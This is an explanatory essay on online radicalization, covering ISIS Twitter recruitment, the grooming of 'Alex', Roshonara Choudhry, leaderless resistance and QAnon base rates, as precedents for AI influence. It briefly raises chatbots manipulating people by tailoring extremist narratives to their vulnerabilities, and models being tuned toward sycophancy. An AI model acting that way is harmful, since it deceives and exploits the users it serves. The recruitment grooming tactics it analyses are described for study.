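# Online radicalization, QAnon and what they show about influence by AI

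## What it means to radicalize someone at a distance

Online radicalization is the process of coming to hold extremist beliefs, or to act on them, through material and contacts on the internet. The two most discussed cases are jihadist recruitment, above all by the Islamic State (ISIS), and QAnon. ISIS is an armed group that held large parts of Syria and Iraq in the mid-2010s. QAnon is an American conspiracy theory that began in 2017. Its followers believe that a satanic cabal of child abusers controls governments and the media, and that Donald Trump is secretly working to bring it down.

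Both cases come up in arguments about artificial intelligence because they look like precedents. An AI system that changed what people believe or value would mostly have to do it through a screen, to a great many people at once, without being able to detain or hurt anyone, and these two movements seem to have done that. Lavie-Driver and van der Linden (2025) argue in *Social media, AI, and the rise of extremism during intergroup conflict* that recruitment depends on trust, and that a chatbot (a program that converses in ordinary language) could befriend people and fit its story to each person's vulnerabilities on a scale no human recruiter could match. To show how far ISIS reached, they cite a collection of 17 million pro-ISIS tweets, with over 71 million retweets. Those figures measure how much people posted, but it is much harder to find out how many people's minds the posts changed, and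 in what respect.

### Beliefs, values and acts

Neumann (2013), in *The trouble with radicalization*, traces most disputes over the word to ambiguity about whether the process ends in a belief or an act. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police defined radicalization as a movement from moderate beliefs to extremist views. The British government's 2009 definition also included taking part in terrorist groups. Researchers call the adoption of extremist beliefs cognitive radicalization and the turn to extremist acts behavioral radicalization. A man who comes to think that bombing civilians is justified, but tells nobody and goes on with his job, has radicalized cognitively. His brother radicalizes behaviorally if he joins an attack out of loyalty to a friend, with no interest in the doctrine.

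People like the brother are common enough that *Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) describes opinion and action as two separate pyramids. The opinion pyramid rises from people who do not care about a cause, through those who sympathize with it and those who justify violence for it, to those who feel a personal duty to take up violence. The action pyramid rises from doing nothing, through legal activism and illegal action, to attacks on civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid, and some reach the top of the action pyramid for revenge, status, escape or love without having climbed the opinion pyramid.

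Researchers still dispute how much beliefs matter to violence. The psychologists John Horgan and Randy Borum have argued that the preoccupation with extremist belief hindered the understanding of terrorist behavior, since most radicals never become terrorists and many terrorists are not deeply ideological. Neumann accepts both facts but replies, according to Whittaker (2022) in *Online radicalisation*, that nobody can explain why quietist Salafists avoid violence and al-Qaeda does not without looking at what each believes about when violence is permissible. For the comparison with AI, beliefs matter even apart from violence, because a system that shifted the convictions of millions of people would be a serious matter even if none of them ever broke a law.

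"Online radicalization" is an even vaguer term than "radicalization." Whittaker cites a literature search in which only 21% of sources on online radicalization defined it. News reports apply it to anything from reading about events overseas to posting an attack plan on a blog. In *Far-Right Online Radicalization*, Marwick, Clancy and Furl argue against using "radicalization" for the spread of far-right ideas, because the word is imprecise, judgmental and tied to a security apparatus that targets Islam. McCauley and Moskalenko think a new name for the same thing would soon appear. The word still seems usable if writers specify each time whether opinions or actions changed.

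Indoctrination is a narrower term that means getting someone to adopt a doctrine by means that weaken their ability to question it. Philosophers disagree about what makes teaching indoctrination, and Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, sorts their answers by what is taught (an ideology), how it is taught (by bypassing the student's reason) and the result (a student who dismisses every challenge). His example of the result is an ISIS instructor who teaches recruits that disbelief is wrong, so they learn to ignore other possibilities they have good reason to consider. Bypassing reason is not quite enough as a criterion, because indoctrinators often teach arguments and rebuttals along with the creed, and their students can debate rather well and still never doubt it. A person can also radicalize without being indoctrinated, by reading widely and reaching a terrible conclusion.

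A change in beliefs is easy to confuse with a change in values, since either can reverse what a person supports. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude, illustrates the difference with someone deciding whether to back a local development that would clear a forest. An assistant might change this person's factual beliefs by leading them to think the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. Or the person might know all about the forest and, under pressure in the conversation, adopt the view that economic needs should override environmental protection. That affects their values, which Sharma and colleagues, following the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, define as guiding principles that hold across situations rather than preferences about one case. Value change in the full sense also has to last. If the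 person accepts the loss of this forest but defends another a month later, their judgment has changed but their values probably have not.

Radicalization can change what people believe about the world, what they value, or both. Someone who becomes convinced that powerful people are abusing children, and wants them arrested, may have much the same values as the neighbors but a wildly false picture of the world. Coming to regard the killing of unbelievers as a duty, however, is a change in values. Most converts in both movements presumably change in both ways, but evidence that a medium can give people false beliefs is weaker evidence that it can change what they care about.

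### What a screen can and cannot do

Earlier fears about remaking minds centered on captivity. After the Korean War, 21 American prisoners and one British prisoner refused to go home, which helped to spread the new word "brainwashing", according to *On 'modified human agents'*. *Brainwashing*, Schein's review for a 1961 yearbook, describes the most intensive form of Chinese "thought reform". The authorities kept the prisoner in custody, underfed and short of sleep, cut off all outside contact, and put him in a cell with inmates further along in their own reform, who pressured him around the clock. Even so, lasting conversion was rare and required some predisposition in the prisoner, and it was virtually absent among the prisoners of war in Korea. A screen cannot impose that custody or exhaustion, or cut a person off from the rest of life. It can carry some of the group pressure, but the user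 is free to log off. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, in a passage that Apologetics Index reprints, contrasted the two-way "telescreen" of George Orwell's *1984* with the Chinese use of people to watch and report, and thought the human method reached deeper.

Software can select what a person sees and, more recently, converse with them. A recommender system chooses and ranks what a user is shown, usually by predicting what they will watch or click. YouTube's recommender has been accused of promoting more and more extreme videos to keep people watching, a claim that *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) traces to the writer Zeynep Tufekci in 2018. Developers train a large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, on a vast body of text until it can continue any passage plausibly, then tune it, partly on people's ratings of its answers.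 Sharma and colleagues note that those ratings can reward sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user in order to please. Unlike a recommender, which picks among things other people have made, a chatbot composes something new for one reader and can reply to them.

### Self-selection and influence

People who see extreme material are more likely to hold extreme views than people who do not. Piazza and Guler, whom Lavie-Driver and van der Linden cite, analyzed some 6,000 people across Arab countries and found that those who used the internet for political news were more likely to support ISIS. The news they found there may have persuaded them. People already sympathetic to ISIS may equally have gone online because their countries' official media did not carry what they wanted to read. This second process is self-selection, in which people seek out material that fits what they already believe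 or want. Influence is the part of a change in belief or value that would not have happened without the exposure.

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a video channel promotes an extreme view, and a survey finds 100 believers among 1,000 of its viewers but only 10 among 1,000 people who have never watched it. That difference could suggest that the channel radicalizes many of its viewers. Suppose researchers had also asked everyone the same question before the viewers first watched, and no one has given up the view since.

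| | 1,000 viewers | 1,000 non-viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the view now | 100 | 10 |
| Held it at the start | 90 | 5 |
| Did not hold it at the start | 910 | 995 |
| Converted in between | 10 (1.1% of 910) | 5 (0.5% of 995) |

Ninety of the hundred believers believed before they started watching the channel. Ten of the other 910 viewers converted, and non-viewers converted at about half that rate. The tenfold difference between viewers and non-viewers therefore shrinks to a twofold one. The channel's influence could explain the remaining 0.6 percentage points, or about five of the original hundred believers.

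Even those five are doubtful. Somebody who loses a job, grows bitter and starts looking for a culprit may come across the channel while moving toward a view he would have reached without it. He counts as a convert in the survey because he did not hold the view when he first watched, but his thinking was already changing, and that change led him to the channel. More surveys would reduce this doubt but not remove it. Removing it would require a randomized experiment, and researchers can hardly assign people to watch a year of extremist video.

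Even an effect of 0.6 points can change many people's minds if the audience is large. At that rate, a channel with ten million viewers who started out unconvinced would have made about 60,000 converts. This is much of why people worry about recommenders and chatbots. It also means that a large number of converts doesn't prove the technique is powerful.

The example also leaves out what happened to the 90. They count as self-selected, and a tally of conversions ignores them, but a year of watching may have made them surer, angrier or readier to act. Lavie-Driver and van der Linden allow for this with a model of two pathways. On one, extremist content indoctrinates vulnerable people who did not already hold the view. On the other, it reinforces the view in people who did, and may strengthen the link between their beliefs and support for violence. The pathways can strengthen each other, since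 new converts look for more extremist content. Lavie-Driver and van der Linden use "indoctrination" more loosely than the definition above, to cover any seeding of extremist belief, whether or not the person loses the ability to question it. Their model comes from an opinion article and is a way of sorting evidence, so it doesn't measure how common each pathway is. But it does help prevent the common mistake of concluding that material had no effect on an audience because the audience selected itself.

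### The base-rate problem

When an attack happens, investigators go through the attacker's devices and often find extremist material. This is weak evidence that the material caused the attack, because many other people saw similar things, or came to believe them, and did nothing. McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. At least 5% of Muslims in the United States told pollsters that suicide bombing of civilians in defense of Islam was at least sometimes justified. McCauley and Moskalenko project this to about 50,000 adults, compared with perhaps hundreds who had done anything violent or illegal for the jihadist cause.

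In *QAnon*, Moskalenko and McCauley (2021) found an even wider gap between radical opinion and radical action. In a December 2020 poll, 17% of American adults, or about 36 million people by their estimate, agreed that satanic elites who run a child sex ring are trying to control politics and the media. By late February 2021, 56 QAnon followers had committed ideologically motivated crimes, including those in the January 6 attack on the Capitol. That is roughly one offender for every 640,000 people who agreed with the statement. Agreeing with a poll statement is weak evidence of a radical opinion, and the count of offenders was an early one, but the figures would have to change by orders of magnitude to close the gap.

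Measuring how exposure affects the risk of violence requires data on four groups: people who saw the material and attacked, people who saw it and did not, and the same two groups among people who never saw it. Case histories of attackers cover at most two of the four. If all ten attackers in a country had watched a certain preacher, that would be less damning if a million peaceful people had watched him too, including most of the attackers' friends.

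Studies rarely compare terrorists with non-violent people. McCauley and Moskalenko describe one that did, in which Bartlett, Birdwell and King compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 non-violent Muslim radicals from the same countries. Both groups had felt some exclusion from society, distrusted the government and hated its foreign policy, and many in both groups had been through an identity crisis. These things did not distinguish the terrorists from the radicals, though a biographer of any one of the terrorists would have put them at the center of the story. The terrorists differed in, among other things, their loathing of Western culture and their shallower conception of Islam.

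The rarity of attacks does not show that the material is harmless either. If watching something tripled a person's chance of committing an attack, from one in a million to three in a million, a study that followed 10,000 viewers would almost certainly see no attacks. Changes in opinion are far more common than attacks and therefore much easier to measure, which is another reason for treating the two separately.

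### What to ask of each case

How much an episode of online radicalization can tell us about AI depends on whom the material reached, who made the first contact, what changed in the people it reached, what caused the change, and whether it lasted.

The question of who makes first contact gets less attention than it should. A recruiter may write to a stranger, a recommender may show someone a video they didn't ask for, or a person may search for the movement by name. People who search for it have selected themselves, and are already partly drawn to the movement before any persuasion begins. Chatbots complicate this because the user normally starts the conversation and the system then shapes where it goes.

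The old prison studies give some reason for caution about whether a change lasts. Schein followed the Americans who came out of Chinese prisons showing Communist influence. Several reconsidered once they were home and wondered how they could have believed what they had professed. Others wavered, and a few kept their new convictions for good. He thought permanence depended on how well the new attitudes fitted the person's other values and on whether people at home supported them. Someone who converts online has usually not left home, so family, work and old friends continue to influence them throughout, as does what they see online.

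## Leaderless resistance and jihadist forums, 1983 to 2013

In 1983 Louis Beam, a white supremacist who had risen through the Ku Klux Klan, wrote an essay on how to fight the American government without an organization that its agents could penetrate. He published it in 1992 as *Leaderless Resistance*. In a hierarchical movement, one informer, or one member who talks after an arrest, can expose everyone he knows. Beam proposed instead that individuals and very small cells share a doctrine but take no orders. They would follow events, like anyone else, through newspapers, leaflets and computers.

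Beam credited the idea to Ulius Amoss, an intelligence officer who suggested it in 1962 as a way to resist a Communist takeover. A historical article, also called *Leaderless Resistance*, finds that American neo-Nazis used the method in the early 1970s, a decade before Beam wrote. But Beam gave the concept its full definition, and the Anti-Defamation League, which monitors extremist groups, treats him in *Extremism in America* (1999) as the idea's first important proponent.

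Leaderless resistance has obvious drawbacks. Without a central organization, nobody can pool money and skills for a large operation, train a novice, or call off an attack that would embarrass the cause. Nobody controls the doctrine either, since followers will go to whoever publishes the most appealing version. The movement also has to rely on publications for the persuasion that recruiters and commanders used to do in person, and Beam had little evidence that reading alone would move many people to act.

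Abu Musab al-Suri, a Syrian who had trained jihadists in Afghanistan, came to a similar design after his own side's defeats. The Syrian government had crushed the Islamist revolt he joined as a young man, and in 2001 the American invasion destroyed the Afghan camps. In a treatise of some 1,600 pages, which circulated online from the mid-2000s, he argued that secret hierarchies could no longer survive modern policing because each arrest led to the next. He wanted "a system, not an organization", in which small cells with no ties to one another would act under a common name and doctrine. Al-Suri also saw that this system would depend heavily on media. *Research Perspectives on Online Radicalisation* (Meleagrou-Hitchens and Kaderbhai, 2017) quotes his call for an "informational resistance" that would use satellite television and the internet to "entice people to action".

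### From bulletin boards to forums and video

The far right was online well before the web. Beam announced the Aryan Liberty Net, a bulletin board that users dialed into by telephone, in a text that the Southern Poverty Law Center reproduces in *Louis Beam* (2010). According to Meleagrou-Hitchens and Kaderbhai, the neo-Nazis who first saw the medium's potential in 1983 wanted it for debate and for pooling resources, and did not think of radicalization as its main use.

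Static websites, which work much like pamphlets but cost almost nothing to distribute, followed in the 1990s. Fewer than half of the groups on the US list of foreign terrorist organizations had a website in 1998, and nearly all did by the end of 1999. The number of jihadist sites grew from 12 in 1998 to 4,500 in 2006. Von Behr, Reding and colleagues give both counts in *Radicalisation in the digital era* (2013), a study for the research institute RAND Europe, and point out that nobody had shown that more websites meant more people were radicalized.

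Forums let readers reply. Stormfront, the best-known white nationalist forum, accumulated more than 11 million posts, and from 2012 to early 2015 its members started about 5,800 new threads a month. Al-Shumukh, a leading jihadist forum, had around 150 new threads a day in the spring of 2012. *Determining the Role of the Internet in Violent Extremism and Terrorism* (Conway, 2017) gives these figures and quotes the researcher Aaron Zelin, who complained in 2013 that hardly anyone had studied how much people other than counterterrorism analysts read jihadist propaganda. The more trusted jihadist forums required passwords, which kept out casual visitors and made members feel they had been admitted to something exclusive.

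Forums could give a lonely sympathizer company, a small reputation to protect and repeated contact with people who took the doctrine for granted. Regulars met the same people every night, under names they all recognized, and could gain status among them. One former far-right activist, whom RAND's literature review quotes, called the internet the easiest way to make contacts and "to gain reputation and advance". A participant in a British program for people at risk of extremism valued losing the feeling "that it's just you with these feelings". Forums could also put people off, and one convicted terrorist in the study gave up on chat rooms because the infighting dismayed him.

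Online video came last, and it made preachers prominent again. Recruiters had long passed around sermons on cassettes and VHS tapes, but they had to find each listener. A former al-Qaeda member told RAND that he used to go from café to café looking for listeners, and that the internet had taken the business "from retail to wholesale". After YouTube opened in 2005, anyone could upload a sermon, and viewers could find it without knowing any extremists.

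### Sageman against Hoffman

By 2008 terrorism researchers were openly quarreling over whether jihad had become leaderless. Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist who had worked with Afghan fighters for the CIA in the 1980s, argued in his book *Leaderless Jihad* that the main threat to the West now came from "bunches of guys", friends or classmates who radicalized together and planned their own attacks, rather than from al-Qaeda's commanders. From about 2004, he wrote, online interaction had replaced meeting in person. Sageman thought that conversation in forums and chat rooms changed people's minds, while propaganda images only reinforced what they already believed. His evidence was a database of more than 500 people and trial records from eight countries.

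In *The Myth of Grass-Roots Terrorism* (2008), Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism scholar at Georgetown University, replied that al-Qaeda's central organization was still active and directing attacks. He cited the American intelligence agencies' 2007 estimate that the group had regained a haven in Pakistan, with its top leaders and operational lieutenants. He also cited the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, who said in 2006 that there were nearly 30 known plots, often linked to al-Qaeda in Pakistan. In 1999, British authorities believed that some 3,000 British Muslims had trained in terrorist camps abroad. Hoffman thought that groups that looked local and spontaneous were partly the result of years of deliberate recruitment.

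Sageman and Hoffman differed more in tone than in substance. In an exchange that *Foreign Affairs* printed that summer, Sageman said he had called al-Qaeda's core contained, not dead, and considered the self-formed groups the main threat but not the only one. Hoffman pointed to the book's first paragraph, where Sageman wrote that the threat had evolved from the core into these groups. Sageman also objected that Hoffman relied on officials' summaries, which cannot be cross-examined the way a defendant can in court. Hoffman answered that Sageman had published the names behind his previous book's data but not behind this one's. The omission is awkward because Sageman demands scientific standards of everyone else.

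Money was also at stake in the dispute. *A Not Very Private Feud Over Terrorism* (2008), a *New York Times* article, explained that if the danger lay in plots directed from abroad, funding would continue to go to the CIA and the military. The journalist Peter Bergen, who sided with Hoffman, told the paper that "leaderless things don't produce big outcomes". Sageman's own material gives this some support, since he noted that bombs built only from website instructions had either failed to explode or done little damage.

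Later cases gave some support to both Hoffman and Sageman. Hoffman's account fits Bryant Neal Vinas, an American convert who reached al-Qaeda in Pakistan through a friend, and Najibullah Zazi, who had trained with the group there and planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013 had no commander, which fits Sageman's account. Islamic State recruiters later blurred the distinction between directed and leaderless attacks by coaching individual attackers through private messages.

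Sageman's claim about the internet held up less well than his claim about small groups. Tucker (2010), in *Jihad Dramatically Transformed*, examined the six plots that Sageman's book offers as proof. In two of them, the Madrid and Cairo bombings, the plotters had only taken documents or instructions from the web, as terrorists had done before 2004. In the other four, the plotters talked online but also met in person, and only those in a German plot had first met online. Sageman also wrote that feelings formed online are stronger than those formed offline "in almost every measurement". The review article he cited reports a much narrower finding, that in two experiments people who first met over the internet liked each other more than people who first met face to face.

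Tucker adds an analysis of captured records on 177 foreign fighters in Iraq. About 97% had met their recruitment coordinator through a social, family or religious connection, and only 3.4% mentioned the internet. These men came from the Middle East and North Africa, where far fewer people were online than in Europe at the time, so we can learn little from these figures about a student in London with her own laptop.

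### Roshonara Choudhry and Anwar al-Awlaki

On May 14, 2010, Roshonara Choudhry, 21, went to a public meeting with her member of parliament, Stephen Timms, and stabbed him twice in the stomach because he had voted for the Iraq war. Timms survived. Four hours after her arrest, she explained herself to two detectives. The transcript is one of the fullest first-hand accounts of online radicalization from this period. *Some observations on the stabber of Stephen Timms* (Hasan, 2010) reprints it from the *Guardian*.

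She said she had always been quite religious and used to watch YouTube videos in which converts told how they had become Muslims. She came across Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born preacher in Yemen who recruited for al-Qaeda, among the related videos the site listed beside them. "I wasn't searching for him," she said. She liked how clearly he explained things and was surprised at how little she knew about her own religion. In November 2009 she downloaded his complete recorded lectures, more than a hundred hours of them, and began with about two a day. She listened alone, prayed at home and went to no mosque. When the detectives asked whom she turned to with questions, she said there was no one to ask.

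In 2003 Choudhry opposed the Iraq war "like everyone else", without strong feelings. A few years later, on a school visit to Timms, a classmate berated him over his vote, and Choudhry was embarrassed and wished the girl would be quiet. The lectures persuaded her that Muslims had a duty to fight for the people of Iraq, but she assumed that this was for men. In April 2010 she watched a video of Abdullah Azzam, a theorist of jihad who had died twenty years earlier, saying that the duty also fell on women. She began planning within days. On a parliamentary website she found that Timms had backed the war in almost every vote. She left King's College London, where by her own account she was the top student, because it had given an award to the Israeli politician Shimon Peres and had a department for tackling radicalization.

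Her beliefs about the facts seem to have changed less than her sense of what she had to do. The civilian deaths and prison photographs that she said had moved her were real, and millions of people were angry about them. Hasan, who thought the preachers had brainwashed her, also insisted that they could not have done it without Iraq. The recordings convinced her that there was an obligation to act, and then that it applied to her. If her account is right, her values changed, largely because of two men who never knew she existed.

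The account may not be complete. She told the detectives that she had kept her plan secret because anyone who knew would be implicated, but that is also a reason to conceal the names of people who did know. According to the London Review of Books' *Acting Alone*, the police found it hard to accept that she had acted alone. RAND reports that prosecutors reviewed the case several times for links to known extremists, and that specialists still regard her as an outlier. She had also visited Revolution Muslim, a website run by American jihadist sympathizers. Elizabeth Pearson, who wrote a study of the case, says in Policy & Internet's *We should pay more attention to the role of gender in Islamist radicalisation* (2017) that questions remain about her other contacts. Pearson suggests that offline Islamist circles had little room for a woman on her own terms, and that this may have pushed her toward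 the internet. If so, part of the recordings' apparent influence was self-selection.

The base-rate problem applies here too, since by Choudhry's account everybody listened to al-Awlaki. Her case shows that recordings can be enough, or nearly enough, to radicalize someone, but not how often this happens. Through recordings, al-Awlaki could not notice her doubts or answer her questions, so she had to work out by herself how a general duty applied to one politician in east London.

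Her extreme beliefs do not seem to have lasted. A judge sentenced her to life with a minimum of 15 years. By early 2022 the police had passed on to Timms three letters from her, and he told a broadcaster that she said she was sorry in the third, according to The National's *British MP Stephen Timms open to meeting extremist who stabbed him* (2022). The Parole Board approved her release in June 2025, and the panel described her behavior as exemplary, according to Arab News' *Student who stabbed Labour MP in east London in 2010* (2025). She had taken part in programs about her beliefs, and a prisoner who wants parole has reason to express regret, so it is difficult to say when her mind changed or what changed it.

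### What RAND Europe found in 15 cases

Researchers had been writing about online radicalization for years, mostly without talking to anyone who had gone through it. Von Behr and colleagues reviewed more than 150 publications and found only 18 based on empirical data. They took five common claims from this literature and compared them with 15 British cases, using trial records, data from seized computers, and interviews with investigators and some of the subjects. Nine of the 15 people had terrorism convictions, one was a former al-Qaeda member, and five were in Channel, the government's program for people whom the police consider vulnerable to extremism.

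| Claim | What the 15 cases showed |
|---|---|
| The internet creates more opportunities to radicalize | Supported in all of them |
| It acts as an echo chamber | Supported in most |
| It speeds radicalization up | Unclear; it made the process easier, not necessarily faster |
| It lets people radicalize without physical contact | Not supported in most |
| It increases self-radicalization, with no contact of any kind | Not supported in most |

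The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had searched news reports for convictions in which the internet seemed to play a part, and the police suggested similar cases, so the study was almost bound to find that the internet mattered in all 15. The same selection makes the fourth row stronger evidence, because even among people chosen for their use of the internet, most had offline contacts who could have influenced them. One offender had influenced another and had brought back a disc of extremist material from a conference, although newspapers had reported that the pair radicalized entirely online. Another man met a recruiter from Pakistan at a mosque in Dewsbury, and the recruiter then groomed him over the internet.

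The echo-chamber finding is limited, as the study acknowledges, because the police computer data mostly came from late in a person's radicalization. One would expect data from that stage to contain little that challenged his views, whatever he had read earlier. The study also had no comparison group of people who stayed peaceful. Larger sets of offender records have since allowed better tests.

### The proposed mechanisms

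By 2013, there were several explanations of how the internet might radicalize people. The political scientist Peter Neumann gathered six of them, which *Rethinking Online Radicalization* (Whittaker, 2022) summarizes. Two concern propaganda, which may raise support for violence by reminding people of death, or may cause moral outrage by showing footage of suffering Muslims. The other four concern interacting with people online.

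Online disinhibition is the tendency to say things from behind a username that one would not say to someone's face, so hostile talk becomes more common. In an echo chamber, members hear their own views from everyone else until deviant ideas seem normal. In role-play, a person acts bolder and more zealous on the forum than they really are, and may start trying to live up to that persona. The last mechanism is reach, which lets somebody in a small town with no extremists find a network on another continent.

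The theories are all plausible, but hardly anyone had tested them. Whittaker found that, except for one model based on Canadian foreign fighters, they rested on anecdotes or were borrowed from other parts of social science and never tested on terrorists. Some of the mechanisms could just as easily have the opposite effect. Conway describes the argument that a man who rages on a forum every night may be satisfying his wish to act, in which case disinhibition would reduce violence. Other forum users are showing off and never meant what they wrote.

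Conway also criticizes the skeptics, many of whom assumed that recruits must meet somebody in person, as if talking on a forum were not social contact. She finds no better evidence for this than for the tabloid claim that girls were being brainwashed in their bedrooms. MI5 reported that people involved in at least seven of ten attack plots in Britain had read *Inspire*, al-Qaeda's English-language magazine, launched in 2010. Conway notes that no one could tell whether the magazine had led them to plan attacks or whether they read it because they were already planning one.

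## Islamic State recruitment online, 2014 to 2019

Anwar al-Awlaki's recordings reached Roshonara Choudhry but could not answer her questions. ISIS had many members and sympathizers who could answer questions from potential recruits. They posted in public, especially on Twitter, and some of them talked privately with whoever responded, occasionally for hours a day. The public posts reached a great many people with almost no effort. Private conversations took far more work, but they let a recruiter find out what a particular person wanted and doubted.

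### Broadcasting on Twitter

Early claims about the size of ISIS's following on Twitter rested on small samples. Berger and Morgan (2015) tried to count it in *The ISIS Twitter Census*. They started with 454 accounts they had already identified as supporters and collected all of the roughly 49,000 accounts those supporters followed. They did not collect the supporters' followers, because journalists, researchers and spies also follow ISIS accounts, but supporters seldom follow them back. They then ranked the accounts by how likely each was to belong to an open supporter and checked the ranking against samples they had read and coded by hand. About 93% of the top 20,000 were supporters.

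From this Berger and Morgan estimated that supporters used at least 46,000 accounts between early October and late November 2014. Their upper limit is less certain, since they give 70,000 in the summary and 90,000 in the body of the report, but they thought the true number was near the low end. These figures count accounts, not people, and not all of the accounts were active at once. Twitter had 284 million monthly users at the time, so 46,000 accounts would be only about one in 6,000. Three quarters of the supporters had set their language to Arabic and almost one in five to English, and they were not mainly Westerners. Only 292 of the 20,000 accounts revealed their location, most often in Syria, Iraq or Saudi Arabia, and none of those was in the United States.

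The typical supporter had 177 followers, and about 44% of all the supporters' followers were other accounts in the same collection. Supporters talked mostly to each other, which should have limited the attention they attracted, but between 500 and 2,000 very active accounts made up for this by posting the same material in short bursts. The bursts could push a hashtag onto Twitter's list of trending topics, and from there into search results and onto other websites. Supporters also had an app that posted automatically from thousands of their accounts until Twitter shut it down in June 2014. These methods could show ISIS material to people who had never looked for it, which was harder to do with a password-protected forum or a recorded lecture.

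ISIS supporters posted about much more than the beheadings that news coverage concentrated on. *From Isolation to Radicalization* (Mitts, 2018) sorts millions of tweets by ISIS activists and their followers into categories. Its examples include tweets about a fighter's wedding in Raqqa, a report on how the group ran daily life there, and health services in ISIS territory. Others greet "All Islamic State Brothers", describe the bombing of Syrian towns, or ask why people find ISIS brutality more shocking than Western brutality. One praises young boys who are ready to blow themselves up. ISIS wanted doctors, wives and whole families as well as fighters, so it had reason to present itself as a functioning country.

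Much of this appealed to wishes that people already had. A false picture of the caliphate in these tweets could attract someone who longed for a home, a marriage and a purpose, without changing their values. Mitts gives the example of Ali Shukri Amin, a teenager in Virginia who found relief from a troubled life among ISIS activists on Twitter and went on to spread their propaganda to thousands of followers. The number of posts may also have helped. *The impact of digital communications technology on radicalization and recruitment* (Meleagrou-Hitchens, Alexander and Kaderbhai, 2017) discusses Daniel Koehler's interviews with former German neo-Nazis. Koehler argues that heavy social media activity makes a movement look as if it has reached critical mass, which encourages followers to commit themselves further.

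### The case of "Alex"

Private recruitment is harder to study because the messages rarely become public. One exception is "Alex", a 23-year-old babysitter and Sunday school teacher in rural Washington State. She and her family let the *New York Times* read her emails, private messages and Skype chats. *ISIS and the Lonely Young American* (Callimachi, 2015) reconstructs what happened. Gulf News also ran the story, as *How a young American fell in love with Daesh* (Daesh is an Arabic name for ISIS).

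Alex made the first contact with ISIS supporters. In August 2014 she learned from a news alert that ISIS had beheaded the journalist James Foley. She had heard of neither, and went on Twitter to find people who approved, "so that I could understand why they were doing it". This was an odd kind of self-selection, because she was looking for a view that horrified her. The people she found answered politely and asked about her family and her plans. She had dropped out of college, lived with her grandparents far from anyone her own age and was often alone. Her therapist thought that fetal alcohol syndrome had also left her with poor judgment.

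By October she was chatting for hours every day with a man who said he was an ISIS fighter near Damascus. He had her install an app that sent a daily saying of the Prophet, and asked her to reread the Bible and report how Jesus described himself. His approach resembled the one in a recruiting manual that American forces had recovered in 2009, written by al-Qaeda in Iraq, the group that became ISIS. Under the manual, recruiters should spend as much time as possible with a prospect, share the person's joys and sadness, and start with religious ritual without mentioning jihad. When the man vanished, others took over. A user who called himself Faisal and said he lived near Manchester talked with her from mid-afternoon until as late as ten at night, or 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. his time. Callimachi told MPR News (2015) that it was "very much a courtship", although Alex described her talks with Faisal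 as platonic. Her new friends mailed her books, headscarves, chocolate and money.

They also kept her away from anyone who might have disagreed with them. Alex was excited to find a mosque five miles from her house, but Faisal told her not to go, saying the government had infiltrated it. The mosque's leaders had publicly disavowed ISIS. Faisal also advised her to hide her conversion, even from her family. She went on teaching Sunday school and kept her headscarf in the back of her truck. Her church did little to counter their influence. When she took her questions about the Trinity to the pastor, she said, he showed her out after 15 minutes and told her to trust in the mystery of God.

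Each step she took was small. She stayed seated during communion and learned to pray beside her bed. On December 28 she declared her faith on Twitter. The first two people to read the post served as her witnesses, and her following doubled within hours. In mid-February, after other Twitter users warned her that she was being groomed, she promised to tell Faisal to stop sending gifts. Then an ISIS supporter accused her of being a spy, and her friends began to block her. Within days of trying to get away from them, she begged to be let back in and offered her Twitter password to anyone who wanted to check her messages. Faisal vouched for her, and she had to sit through a long interrogation over Skype.

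Three days after Alex mentioned being cleared, Faisal brought up marriage, and on February 19 he suggested that she fly to Austria to meet a husband, bringing her 11-year-old brother as the required male relative. He never named Syria, but Alex understood that he wanted her to go there. She did not go. Her grandmother, who had noticed her awake at night with a tablet, confronted Faisal over Skype in late March. He said the marriage offer had been a joke, he and his friends did not agree with terrorism, and he would leave Alex alone. The family changed her Twitter and email passwords but forgot about Skype. When she logged in during a family vacation, Faisal wrote to her right away, and they were still exchanging messages months later.

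Within a few months, Alex had changed her religion and stopped believing what the press said about ISIS, but it isn't clear that she ever came to approve of killing. She had questioned the beheadings early on, and later discussed the justification for suicide bombing with a supporter whose real name she did not know. She also went back to Faisal after she had stopped trusting him, because she missed his company, so her attachment to him seems to have been stronger than her belief in the doctrine.

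The people behind several dozen accounts spent thousands of hours on Alex over more than six months. Even 2,000 hours is roughly what two people working full time would put in over half a year. Alex converted to Islam but stayed at home. This much effort was possible only because the recruiters were volunteers, who seem to have enjoyed the work. Lavie-Driver and van der Linden worry about chatbots largely because software could give anyone the same attention, all night, without volunteers. Alex may have required an unusual amount of work, though, because recruiters had to convert her to Islam before they could interest her in ISIS. A Muslim who already sympathized with the group would presumably have taken less time.

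### Virtual entrepreneurs

Other ISIS members used private messages to encourage sympathizers abroad to carry out attacks. Terrorism researchers call these members virtual entrepreneurs, because they found the sympathizers, introduced them to one another and sometimes directed their plots. Al-Awlaki had done some of this by email, but encrypted messaging apps made it much easier. The best-known virtual entrepreneur was Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who joined ISIS in Syria around 2013 and belonged to a group of about a dozen English speakers that the FBI called "the Legion".

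At least eight of the 38 ISIS-inspired plots and attacks in the United States between March 2014 and March 2017 involved contact with someone like Hussain. In Europe, 19 of 38 ISIS-linked plots and attacks between 2014 and October 2016 involved online instruction. Such contact did not necessarily cause the plots. Munir Abdulkader, a young man in Ohio, was already tweeting in support of ISIS and wanted to travel to Syria before he contacted Hussain. The two decided that going to an airport had become too dangerous, and an American prosecutor said that Hussain then "helped push him to a different course", a plan for an attack at home. Hussain influenced the plans of someone who already held the beliefs. In another case, Hussain and another Legion member asked a Minnesota man who had been debating ISIS members online to carry out an attack, but he refused.

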